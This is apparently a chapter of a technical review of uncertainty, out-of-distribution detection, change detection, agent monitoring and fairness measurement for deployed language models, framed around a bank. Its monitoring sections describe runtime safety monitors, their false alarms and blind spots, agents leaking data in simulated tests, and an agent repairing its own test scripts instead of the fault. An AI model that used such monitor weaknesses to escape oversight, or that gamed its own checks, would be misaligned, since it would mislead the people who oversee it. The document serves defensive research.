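In five tests on question sets, the researchers retrained the model as it worked. The failure rate among released answers never exceeded the budget in 100 repeated runs, and the system released at least half of its answers. The budgets were loose, allowing failure rates of 15% to 40%. When the researchers reordered questions to create difficult shifts, the system released nothing in 9 of 16 tests, although they describe the method as "non-refusing".

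This method would be harder to use for actions because it checks every output, including those it withholds. A program can check a withheld answer against a medical rule, but to check a withheld action, someone has to work out what would have happened if the agent had taken it. If a program can decide this in advance, for example by confirming that an email's recipient is named in the loan file, the bank should just block every action that fails. The statistical method is useful when the result of a check comes too late to block the action, but such results are also the hardest to get for actions that never happened. The guarantee would still hold if the bank checked only the actions it allows, but the system could never approve a looser threshold.

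### Asking the user to clarify

Requests for confirmation and clarification both interrupt the user, but they get different information. If the bank's agent asks, "May I enter an income of £3,000?", an employee may approve without noticing that the figure is before tax. If it asks, "Should I use income before or after tax?", the question points the employee to the problem, and the answer also helps with later steps. Ren and colleagues' robot can ask the second kind of question because its conformal set contains the options it can't decide between. CORA's risk score shows only that something may be wrong, so a second model has to work out what to ask.

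Asking the user for clarification helps when the user knows the answer, but not when the user can't tell whether a link is malicious or when the request itself is harmful, as in a third of Phone-Harm's potentially harmful tasks. Asking is least disruptive before the agent starts work, when there is nothing to undo. An agent could decide when to ask by estimating its chance of success, although such estimates are often too high.

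None of these experiments measured outcomes for real users. Ren and colleagues used physical robots in staged scenes and assumed that people would answer correctly, so their results don't show what happens when a tired employee has to answer dozens of questions a day. Feng and colleagues used phones with invented accounts. Khosravi and Huo updated their models during the tests, but on benchmark questions. Yu and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues replayed logged tasks, so they couldn't observe how an agent reacts to a blocked action or how well a person finishes the work. Yu and colleagues also ran their guard live on 64 benchmark tasks and confirmed that it made the same decisions as in replay, but they didn't test whether those decisions helped users.

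A bank could measure the benefit of a guard by randomly assigning low-risk files to its agent with or without one. It would need to count the errors in the finished files, the files left half done and the hours staff spent handling interruptions.

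## What counts as unfamiliar input for a model trained on much of the web?

A bank fits its chatbot's confidence threshold and its agent's guard to past cases, and any conformal guarantee lapses when new cases differ from them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could warn the bank when this happens. For the loan-screening classifier, the detector compares each application with the training set, a table the bank owns. For a language model, the bank must first decide what to compare the input with.

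### Choosing a reference set

The training data of a large language model makes a poor reference set because it is so vast and mixed that few requests fall clearly outside it, and developers often keep it secret. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, point out that processing all of it would be impractical even with access, and that a small sample could easily be unrepresentative.

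The training data also comes in stages: web text for pretraining, then example answers to instructions and people's preferences for post-training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, therefore define unfamiliarity separately for each stage. An input x is OOD for stage k if

p_k(x) < τ_k,

where p_k(x) is the probability of x in that stage's data and τ_k is a threshold. It is OOD for the model if it is OOD for any stage that matters to the task. For example, a programming request in an unusual format may be familiar from pretraining but foreign to the example instructions. If the model fails on it, the problem is probably that it didn't follow the instruction, so looking up more facts wouldn't help.

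The definition makes sense, but hardly anyone can apply it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can often see only part of the pretraining data, or none. They also leave open how to set the thresholds and which stages matter to a given task.

A bank could instead use its own normal traffic as the reference set, since it has every request on file. This can change which inputs count as unfamiliar. A request for a cake recipe is familiar from every stage of training but unusual in the bank's traffic. The training data contains nothing about a savings account that the bank launched last week, but many customers may be asking about it.

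In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a detector of this second kind for Google's Gemma 2 models. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder translates the activations at each layer into about 16,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. The detector records the ten most active features at each layer and learns from the application's own requests which features in one layer tend to follow those in the layer before. It flags requests with rare transitions.

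In a preliminary comparison, checking only which features were active gave an average AUROC of 0.84, while checking pairs of features from adjacent layers gave 0.92. The smaller Gemma model did much worse on a dataset with 150 narrow types of request. The researchers attribute this to many types activating the same features. A bank could have similar trouble if it wanted one agent to handle lost cards and another to handle stolen ones.

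### Why likelihood fails

A language model computes probabilities anyway, so the obvious detector flags text that the model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_t),

where p_t is the probability the model gave to token t, and T is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4.

A detector that flags only improbable text can miss unfamiliar input, because normal text is not the most probable text. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but a real sequence will almost always have about 600 heads. The detector would treat 1,000 heads in a row as normal. Similarly, a language model may assign high probability to a page of repeated boilerplate, although no customer would send one.

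Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, showed that perplexity can be a poor way to detect unfamiliar input. They trained a model to summarize BBC news articles, then gave it articles from other publishers, stories from Reddit and transcripts of chats. The perplexities of its summaries overlapped heavily for familiar and unfamiliar documents. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles, so the AUROC for detecting them was 0.42, worse than guessing.

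This may be partly because the score measures the summary, not the article. The model often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", and a stock sentence like this can be probable whatever the article is about. Perplexity did no better in translation, where its AUROC for an English-to-French model ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 across nine unfamiliar datasets.

### Distance in the model's own features

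Ren and colleagues did better with embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent text. They averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a document (or in its summary), then measured the Mahalanobis distance between that average and the training examples. A classifier can use a separate centre for each label, but a generator has no labels, so they used one centre for all the training examples.

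Some documents are far from everything, for example because they are very short. Ren and colleagues therefore subtracted the distance to a broad background collection of web text. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

RMD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training examples, and μ₀ and Σ₀ are those of the background. Suppose a document has a distance of 900 from the training examples and 950 from the background. Its score is −50, which marks it as familiar. A document with distances of 700 and 600 scores +100 and counts as foreign, although it is closer to the training examples than the first one is.

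The table shows the AUROC for telling foreign documents from BBC articles, using embeddings of the summaries.

| Foreign documents | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 38 other news publications | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chat transcripts | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the background helped more with embeddings of the articles. For CNN and the Daily Mail, it raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83.

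Some of these figures have not held up in later work. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, ran similar tests and found an AUROC of only 0.63 for the plain Mahalanobis distance on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. With a translation model they had trained themselves, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.91 for translations of texts about information technology, compared with 0.34 in the earlier test. A developer therefore can't assume that either score will work, or fail, on a new model without testing it.

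### Several clusters and misleading averages

A single centre summarises the training examples well only if they form one cluster. If half of a bank's questions are about mortgages and half about card fraud, the centre lies between the two groups, and a strange question that falls in the gap can look more normal than a typical mortgage question. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, report that the single-cluster assumption is false for text generators.

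The Rainproof detector compares each input with the most similar reference example, so the number of clusters doesn't matter. It uses the model's output probabilities instead of its embeddings, and therefore needs no access to the model's internals. For each input, it averages the next-token probabilities over the whole output, then measures how much this average differs from the closest one in the reference set.

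Rainproof had an AUROC of 0.86 at detecting a change of subject in translation, compared with 0.78 for the Mahalanobis distance. For conversations, the figures were 0.86 and 0.84. Rainproof did worse when the text was in a different but related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish (0.88 against 0.92). These comparisons don't isolate the effect of clusters, because the two methods use different data and also compare it differently.

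The one general-purpose language model in the study, BLOOMZ, had not been deliberately trained on German. When BLOOMZ translated several languages into English, Rainproof detected the German sentences with an AUROC of only 0.71, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.66. Detection was much harder than with the specialized translation models, even though German is a fairly clear case of unfamiliar input.

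Hofmann and colleagues address a different weakness, which is averaging the tokens within a text. Suppose each token is represented by two numbers. Familiar texts contain one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts contain one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so measuring the distance between averages cannot distinguish them.

Their method, AP-OOD, uses weighted averages and learns the weights from familiar texts. It gives each token z_s a weight proportional to

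exp(β wᵀz_s),

where w is a learned direction and β controls how unequal the weights are. In the example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In a familiar text, the token at (1, 1) gets 98% of the weight, and the weighted average has a value of 1.93 along w. In a foreign text, the two tokens get equal weight and the value is 0, which now gives the foreign text away. AP-OOD adds up the squared differences from the training texts over many such directions. If β is 0, all the tokens count equally, and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

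With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of BBC articles, AP-OOD missed an average of 4.7% of the foreign documents, compared with 27.8% for the best alternative. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the share missed fell from 74% to 13%. But in translation, at the same false-alarm rate, AP-OOD still missed 70% of the foreign sentences, compared with 77% for perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues also caution that a detector's success on a few chosen datasets may not predict how well it will do on untested foreign inputs.

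### Using OOD scores to detect wrong reasoning

Liu and colleagues use OOD scores for another purpose, to detect wrong answers to reasoning questions. They treat each next token as a classifier's label and measure how close the model came to choosing a different one. If z is the embedding from which the model chooses the token, and w_a and w_b are the weights for its first choice and an alternative, the distance to the boundary between them is

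|(w_a − w_b)ᵀz + (b_a − b_b)| / ‖w_a − w_b‖,

where b_a and b_b are constants. The detector averages this distance over the alternatives, adjusts it for the size of the embedding, and then averages over all the tokens in the answer. A small average suggests that the answer is wrong.

The original version for classifiers also used the average embedding of the training data. Since nobody can compute that for a large language model, Liu and colleagues substitute the point where the model would be most undecided between tokens. For Llama 3.2, this point is zero, so the score no longer contains information about the training data. It now measures confidence, so its success doesn't show that wrong reasoning is unfamiliar.

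For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.69 on common-sense questions and 0.76 on each of two sets of mathematics problems, compared with 0.63, 0.70 and 0.73 for perplexity. The distance score also beat perplexity on all three sets for a 32-billion-parameter model, and it added under 3% to the time to generate each token. Its advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

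Liu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but an AUROC of 0.76 implies a high one. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong answers would also flag about 74% of the right ones.

### Treating harmful prompts as unusual ones

Most filters for harmful prompts learn from examples of harm, so they can miss new kinds of attack. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning only what safe prompts look like and flagging everything else. Its detector, T3, converts prompts into embeddings with three models, then measures how each new prompt sits among its neighbours in a collection of about 40,000 safe, ordinary requests and instructions. A statistical model fitted only to safe prompts turns these measurements into a score.

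The table gives the share of safe prompts that a filter wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The ranges cover two versions of T3.

| Benchmark | T3 | Best other filter |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 2–3% | 52% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 16–17% | 67% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 17–21% | 14% |
| OR-Bench (a test for needless refusals) | 22–25% | 15% |
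| XSTest (short, plainly worded questions) | 81–88% | 74% |

Even a 2% false-alarm rate can be a burden when harmful prompts are rare. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, T3 would catch 95 of them and flag about 2,000 safe ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

The OffensEval results probably overstate how well T3 detects harmful content. The harmful examples are social media posts, while the safe ones are mostly instructions to an assistant. A detector could separate them by style alone, and it might flag a harmless post as readily as a harmful one. XSTest's harmful questions look more like ordinary requests, and T3 did badly on them.

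Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate replies that people preferred from ones they rejected, in a dataset where the two often differ by only a few words. Neither T3 nor any other filter did much better than chance. They attribute this to profanity in many of the preferred replies. T3 did much better on harmful requests disguised as study questions, flagging 4.4% of safe prompts when it caught 95% of the disguised ones. But the test doesn't show how often it would flag real students' questions written in the same style.

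### Does unfamiliar input predict error?

Most uses of OOD detection assume that a model is more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. This is less certain for a model that generalizes widely. Suppose 10% of the questions to a bank's chatbot are unfamiliar, and it gets 12% of these wrong, compared with 8% of the rest. For every 1,000 questions, a perfect OOD detector would send the 100 unfamiliar ones to staff and prevent 12 errors. Sending 100 questions chosen at random would prevent about 8. If the chatbot got 60% of the unfamiliar questions wrong, the same detector would prevent 60 errors.

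Darrin and colleagues found both situations in translation. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation against a reference version on a scale up to 100. When the source text was in the wrong language, the average BLEU fell from 60.5 to 18.3, so unfamiliarity was a good warning of poor translation. When only the subject changed, the average fell from 46.9 to 43.3. The next table shows the results for texts on new subjects when each filter's threshold removed about 20% of the familiar texts.

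| Filter | Foreign texts removed | BLEU of foreign texts kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63% | 43.1 |
| Rainproof, with a reference set | 63% | 37.4 |
| Rainproof, without a reference set | 23% | 46.8 |
| Likelihood | 24% | 47.5 |

The two filters that compared texts with a reference set removed the most foreign text, but the translations they kept were no better than before filtering, or worse. One of these filters, a version of Rainproof, must have removed many good translations. The other version of Rainproof measures only how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. That version and the likelihood filter removed far fewer foreign texts but kept better translations. The comparison somewhat favours likelihood because the researchers gave the translation model extra training for that filter. Likelihood also looked less reliable on foreign texts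 in their separate analysis of correlations.

Ren and colleagues found a similar split when people rated the quality of 400 summaries. They measured how well each score matched the ratings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Among summaries of BBC articles, τ was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.05 for the relative distance. When they added three foreign sources, τ rose to 0.30 and 0.39. The distance helped identify summaries from sources the model handled badly, but it barely helped find the bad summaries of BBC articles.

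These results support using the score to estimate the probability that a particular answer to an input is wrong. A model can fail on familiar inputs, such as a request to multiply two twenty-digit numbers, and succeed on unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues note that an agent needs only a usable signal that it is handling an input badly to respond sensibly, not a reconstruction of its training data. The kind of failure also matters, because a calculator would help with the multiplication, while a question about yesterday's news calls for a search.

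The main argument for still measuring unfamiliarity is that a failure predictor needs graded answers to learn from, and may fail on inputs unlike its training data. An OOD detector needs no graded answers, so it can warn the bank that a request is unlike any the predictor has been tested on. Combining the two kinds of score can also help. When Ren and colleagues added each summary's rank by perplexity to its rank by relative distance, τ rose to 0.42 across all four sources, higher than for either score alone. On BBC articles alone, the combination did no better than perplexity.

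Unfamiliar input sometimes matters even if the model would answer it correctly. For example, a bank may not want its chatbot to give out cake recipes, even good ones. It can screen out such requests with a detector that uses the bank's own traffic as the reference set, and it can evaluate the detector by checking whether the right requests are rejected, without grading any answers.

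## Can a change in a running agent's behaviour be detected?

People use "drift" for three different events. A bank's customers may start sending different requests, the company that supplies the language model may change it without changing the model's name, or an agent may lose track of its goal in the middle of a task. Scoring single inputs for unfamiliarity can catch some cases of the first, but it can't detect a changed model if the questions are still ordinary.

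### A different model under the same name

The bank can run a controlled experiment to check whether the model has changed. It sends the model a fixed set of prompts today and again next month, then compares the two batches of replies with a two-sample test. Because the prompts are identical, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the system that answers them.

The test needs a way to measure the difference between two batches of text. Counting identical replies would reveal little, because long replies are almost never identical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token:

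difference = average matches within the old batch + average matches within the new batch − 2 × average matches between the batches.

Suppose that two old replies match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two new ones at 22, and an old and a new one at 15. The difference is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15), or 12. It would be close to zero if nothing had changed. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference of at least 12.

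Gao and colleagues tried this on copies of five models that they had compressed or watermarked. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the median detection rate was 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of the models Meta had published. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the detection rate was below 20% for compressed versions of smaller models, and that running the same model on different software can set off the test.

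Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and compare the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens of its reply. Their test detected slight changes to models with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 instead of $146. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities.

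Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues get around this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) by looking for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost tied. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises only from 50% to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so a few replies are enough to reveal the update. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

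An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 1.2 false alarms a day. To reduce these, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, accumulate evidence across checks, much as Khosravi and Huo do before approving a threshold. In their trials, the system detected a new or compressed model at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. After the system flagged a live service in December 2025, the provider confirmed that it had switched hardware because of a failure.

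Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours, instead of using open-ended text. This works because models differ in which options they pick most often. Suppose that the genuine model picked 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies, and the service under test picks it in 20 of 50. Under Pearson's chi-squared test, a standard comparison of counts, a difference at least this large would occur only about 0.5% of the time if the two were the same model. The researchers asked 16 current models five such questions, 50 times each. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost less than five cents. The test could also raise an alarm when the model was the same but settings such as the system prompt had changed.

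Two-sample tests carry over almost directly from classifiers because they need only two batches and a measure of difference, not a right answer for each input. Miao and colleagues' version also restores the fixed list of labels that a classifier has. The bank also controls the sampling, so the two batches are roughly exchangeable if nothing has changed.

Change detection carries over less well when a fault affects only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite bugs that degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 and affected 16% of one model's requests at their peak. A fault affecting 16% of requests shifts the distribution of replies only 16% as far as the same fault affecting all of them, so a test would need roughly 40 times as many replies to detect it equally well.

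An alarm also doesn't show whether the model has become worse. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the size of the difference and the gap in accuracy (R² of 0.39). An alarm is still a good reason to recheck any threshold fitted to the old model, since even a change of settings can invalidate one. None of these studies measured whether acting on the alarms improved decisions. The fixed prompts test the model rather than the whole agent, so they wouldn't detect a change in the format of the credit bureau's records.

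### Changed requests and changed paths

The bank can't fix what its customers ask, but it can compare this month's requests with last month's. Banks already do this for classifiers with the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where the sum runs over categories of input. If mortgages rise from 10% to 30% of all questions, the index is 0.27, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a major shift. This works for a chatbot that answers single questions, once someone has chosen the categories.

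An agent's inputs are harder to interpret because they depend on its own earlier actions. If an update makes the agent query the credit bureau twice per file instead of once, it will read twice as many bureau records even though the applicants are the same. The bank should therefore test the original requests separately from what the tools return. Steps within a file also tend to resemble one another, so a permutation test should shuffle whole files rather than individual steps. Otherwise, the test would treat 50 files with 20 steps each as 1,000 independent cases and raise too many false alarms.

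Testing the agent's final outputs avoids this problem but can miss a change in how it reaches them. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) give the example of an agent that approves 73% of credit applications both before and after a change, but for different reasons. A dishonest applicant might be able to exploit the new reasons, and the approval rate would look the same until someone did.

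One proposed method converts the agent's written reasoning into embeddings and measures the angle between the average of recent runs and the average of approved ones. In a simulation, it flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten others. But the simulation used artificial vectors in place of written reasoning, with no language model involved, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The bank could also compare logged actions, such as the share of approvals that followed a credit check.

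The simulation shows that an alarm threshold can raise far too many false alarms if it is calibrated on batches of a different size from those compared in live use. The live comparison was between 500 approved runs and 100 recent ones. Calibrating the threshold by splitting the 500 into halves did not account for the extra noise in the smaller batch, so about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest-risk tier were flagged instead of the intended 5%. Calibrating with batches of 500 and 100 fixed this. Real runs could still cause more false alarms than intended, because neighbouring runs are often alike.

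### Catching a run that is going wrong

Comparing an agent's behaviour this month with last month's is too slow to catch an agent losing its goal during a task. The detector has to assess a single trajectory before it finishes, and its developers need examples of trajectories that went wrong.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made their examples by damaging good runs. In some, they changed one step, for instance by inserting faulty reasoning, a wrong tool call or a pointless loop, and had a language model continue the run as if the error were its own. In others, they made the task impossible, or signalled that it was finished, and had the agent carry on regardless. This gave them about 63,000 runs, half of them damaged, with the exact position of each error known.

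The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on most of these runs and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It identified the faulty step in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. When they left household tasks out of the training data, the model still had an F1 score of 83.1% on those tasks, but it located only 38.3% of the errors.

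The researchers did not test the detector on natural failures. This matters because another model wrote the ends of many damaged runs, so the detector could have learned to recognise that model's style. Natural errors may also build up gradually, without a single step where a good run turns bad.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) used natural runs, with no injected faults. It recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment where the agent had opportunities to leak data. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules turn these into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

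A Markov chain fitted to past runs then forecasts violations. From the mild level, an agent has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the next-step risk is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 23.5%.

The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four types of task and raises an alarm when the forecast passes a threshold. On 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of the violations (36 of 38), an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs (4 of 34). A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs.

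Most of this success may come from knowing the type of task. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it began would have caught 96.8% of violations, with false alarms on 11.7% of the safe runs. The labels are also crude because the rules that assign them can't take account of an email's contents. An email sent after the agent has read sensitive data can count as a violation even if it reveals nothing.

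As with filters for harmful prompts, most alarms can be false when violations are rare. As an illustration, suppose that a bank's agent processes 10,000 files, that 1% of the runs go wrong, and that the monitor's error rates stay the same:

- The monitor catches about 95 of the 100 bad runs.
- It also flags about 1,168 of the 9,900 good ones.
- Only 95 of 1,263 alarms, or about 7.5%, are true.

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, 90% of the alarms were true, but over half of the runs contained a violation. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because only 34 runs were safe. Its confidence interval runs from 5%, at which 16% of the bank's alarms would be true, to 27%, at which 3% would be. The monitor could still be useful, depending on how much time and money it takes to handle each alarm, since checking 1,263 files at random would find only about 13 of the bad runs.

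Responding to an alarm takes less effort if the monitor messages the agent instead of sending the case to staff for review. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on natural attempts to fix real software faults. Its monitor, LivePlan, uses fixed rules to detect ten signs of trouble, such as repeating an action, skipping validation or spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase of the work. It then sends the agent a standard message or requests advice from a stronger model. For the most serious signs, it also blocks the next action.

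In one task, an unmonitored agent kept repairing its own test scripts and never fixed the original fault. With LivePlan, the agent began to do the same, but it received advice at step 22 to return to the main code and submitted a working fix at step 33.

The table shows the share of faults fixed on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

| Agent's model | No monitor | Monitor with standard messages | Advice every five steps, no monitor | Monitor with adviser |
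|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Much of the improvement came from the stronger model's advice. Using the monitor to time that advice added 2 to 5 percentage points over giving it every five steps. The full system's gains were smaller, at 3 to 10 points, on tasks where two unmonitored runs had given the same result, so chance may explain part of the overall improvement.

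The researchers don't report how accurately the signs predict failure, but the signs must produce many false alarms. On average, 86% of the unmonitored runs showed at least one sign and 29% succeeded, so at least half of the successful runs must have shown one. These false alarms did little harm. Across the three models, LivePlan turned 92 failures into successes and only 11 successes into failures. A bank could write similar rules for loan files, but it would need its own list of phases and a quick way to check the finished work.

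## Can fairness between groups be measured in open-ended text?

To apply group fairness criteria, an auditor needs a decision about each person, the person's group and, for separation and sufficiency, a true outcome. A bank's loan-screening classifier provides the decisions, and the bank can often find the rest in its records. An auditor of generated text usually lacks some of this information.

| Text | Decision about a person | True outcome | Group |
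|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime story | None | None | Only that of an invented character |
| Reference letter | The employer makes it later | No single correct letter | A name may suggest it |
| Financial advice | The customer makes it later | The bank seldom learns it | Customers seldom state it |

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025) review the main technical definitions of fairness and conclude that a general-purpose language model can't satisfy any of them across all its uses, even with better data.

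The simplest definition, fairness through unawareness, requires that the model never receive the sensitive attribute. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of applicants, but text has no such column. In one of the paper's examples, Alice grew up in Portugal and therefore had an easy trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the grammar, and replacing it with "a country" hides the clue that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Even without explicit mentions of these attributes, language models can often guess a writer's age, gender and location from ordinary posts.

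Group criteria raise a different problem, because whether a model meets them depends on the population. For example, a model that recommends a loan to anyone with a permanent job satisfies independence in a region where 60% of each of two ethnic groups have permanent jobs. The same model violates independence in a region where the shares are 60% and 40%. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population. A general-purpose model has users almost everywhere, and each use may also call for a different criterion and list of sensitive attributes.

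Other definitions run into similar trouble:

- **Individual fairness** requires similar outputs for similar people, so someone has to define "similar" for every use.
- **Counterfactual fairness** requires the same output if the person had belonged to another group. To check this, an auditor has to know what else about the person would then have been different.
- **Fair representations** contain no information about a person's group. Removing gender from a model's internal representations might make its lending advice fairer, but the model may need that information to answer a medical question.
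- **Producer fairness** asks whether a search engine gives websites a fair share of visitors. If a chatbot explains how to roast coffee beans without linking to any website, every website gets an equal share of nothing.

Finally, a system can be unfair even if each of its components is fair. Suppose a bank uses two filters, each of which passes half of the applicants in each group. If both filters pass the same people in the first group but work independently in the second, half of the first group gets through and only a quarter of the second. The cause is the same covariance that can keep a task from being calibrated even when each of its steps is.

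The argument is conceptual, and Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop it mathematically. They also leave open how close a model could come to satisfying each definition. Some of the objections apply to classifiers too. A loan model that is fair in one region can be unfair in another, so banks audit the model on the population they serve. The paper therefore gives good reason to distrust a certificate that a model is fair in general, but it doesn't rule out an audit of one chatbot used by one bank's customers. Anthis and colleagues recommend this kind of context-specific evaluation.

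### Restating the criteria for text

Sterlie and colleagues restated independence by replacing the classifier's decision with a property of the text. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 short anecdotes about people in different professions and recorded each character's gender. Independence then requires that gender (A) and profession (C) be unrelated. They measured the relationship by normalized mutual information,

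NMI = (H(A) + H(C) − H(A, C)) / √(H(A) × H(C)),

where H is entropy. NMI is zero if gender and profession are independent. The result was 0.426, which is stronger than it looks. NMI can't reach 1 here, because a person's gender could never reveal which of many professions they have. With two equally common genders and 40 equally common professions, NMI would be only 0.43 even if every profession were entirely male or entirely female.

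GPT-4 also exaggerated real differences. Women make up 51% of cafeteria attendants in the United States but were 100% of those in the anecdotes. They make up 39% of mathematicians, but 93% of the fictional mathematicians were men. A model that matched the real workforce exactly would still violate independence, so an auditor has to decide whether stories should match the workforce or satisfy independence.

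For separation and sufficiency, the researchers used questions with a right answer. In one test, they told GPT-4 that a doctor and a nurse work together and that "she" performs an operation, then asked who performs it. They wrote six such tasks for three pairs of professions. GPT-4 made no errors when the questions contained no pronouns, but it was wrong every time on five of the six tasks when the pronoun went against the stereotype.

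A harder test showed that the choice of criterion matters. Each prompt described a doctor and a nurse who gave different answers to a medical question, then stated that "he" or "she" was right. When the nurse was right, GPT-4 wrongly picked the doctor 28% of the time with "she" and 59% with "he", a large violation of separation. But when GPT-4 picked the doctor, it was correct 74% of the time with "she" and 67% with "he". An auditor who checked only sufficiency, using a common rule of thumb that tolerates differences of up to 20%, might have found nothing wrong.

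Fairness criteria can be calculated for text, but they no longer compare how real people are treated. In a loan audit, the groups consist of people who receive decisions, while in these text tests they are defined by the gender of a fictional character or a pronoun in a puzzle. The tests measure stereotypes, and researchers still have to show that these lead to worse service for real people.

### Which differences are justified?

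Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose a definition that concerns the people affected. It comes from work in political philosophy on equality of opportunity. Let b be the benefit or harm a person receives, s their morally arbitrary characteristics, such as ethnicity, and d the factors that can justify different treatment, such as need. A system is fair if

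F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d), for every d and every pair s and s′,

where F is the distribution of benefits and harms. People who are alike in the ways that matter should have the same prospects.

Two of the older criteria are special cases of this condition. When b is a decision, the condition is independence if nothing justifies different treatment, and separation if d is the true outcome. But d doesn't have to be an outcome, which is useful when a question has no right answer. For questions about paying off a car loan, the bank could let d be the customer's income, debts and interest rates, and let b be a financial adviser's rating of the reply. Customers with the same finances should then be equally likely to get a useful reply, whatever their ethnicity.

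Truong and colleagues used the definition to examine three existing measures of bias in generated text. One counts words that distinguish descriptions of one group from another, one compares how positive the texts are, and one averages emotion scores for individual words. All three treat any difference between groups as unjustified. This can be a mistake when the groups are occupations. A story about a janitor may be gloomier than one about an office worker because the janitor has worse pay and hours. The measures' scales also can't be compared, and none has a threshold for an acceptable result.

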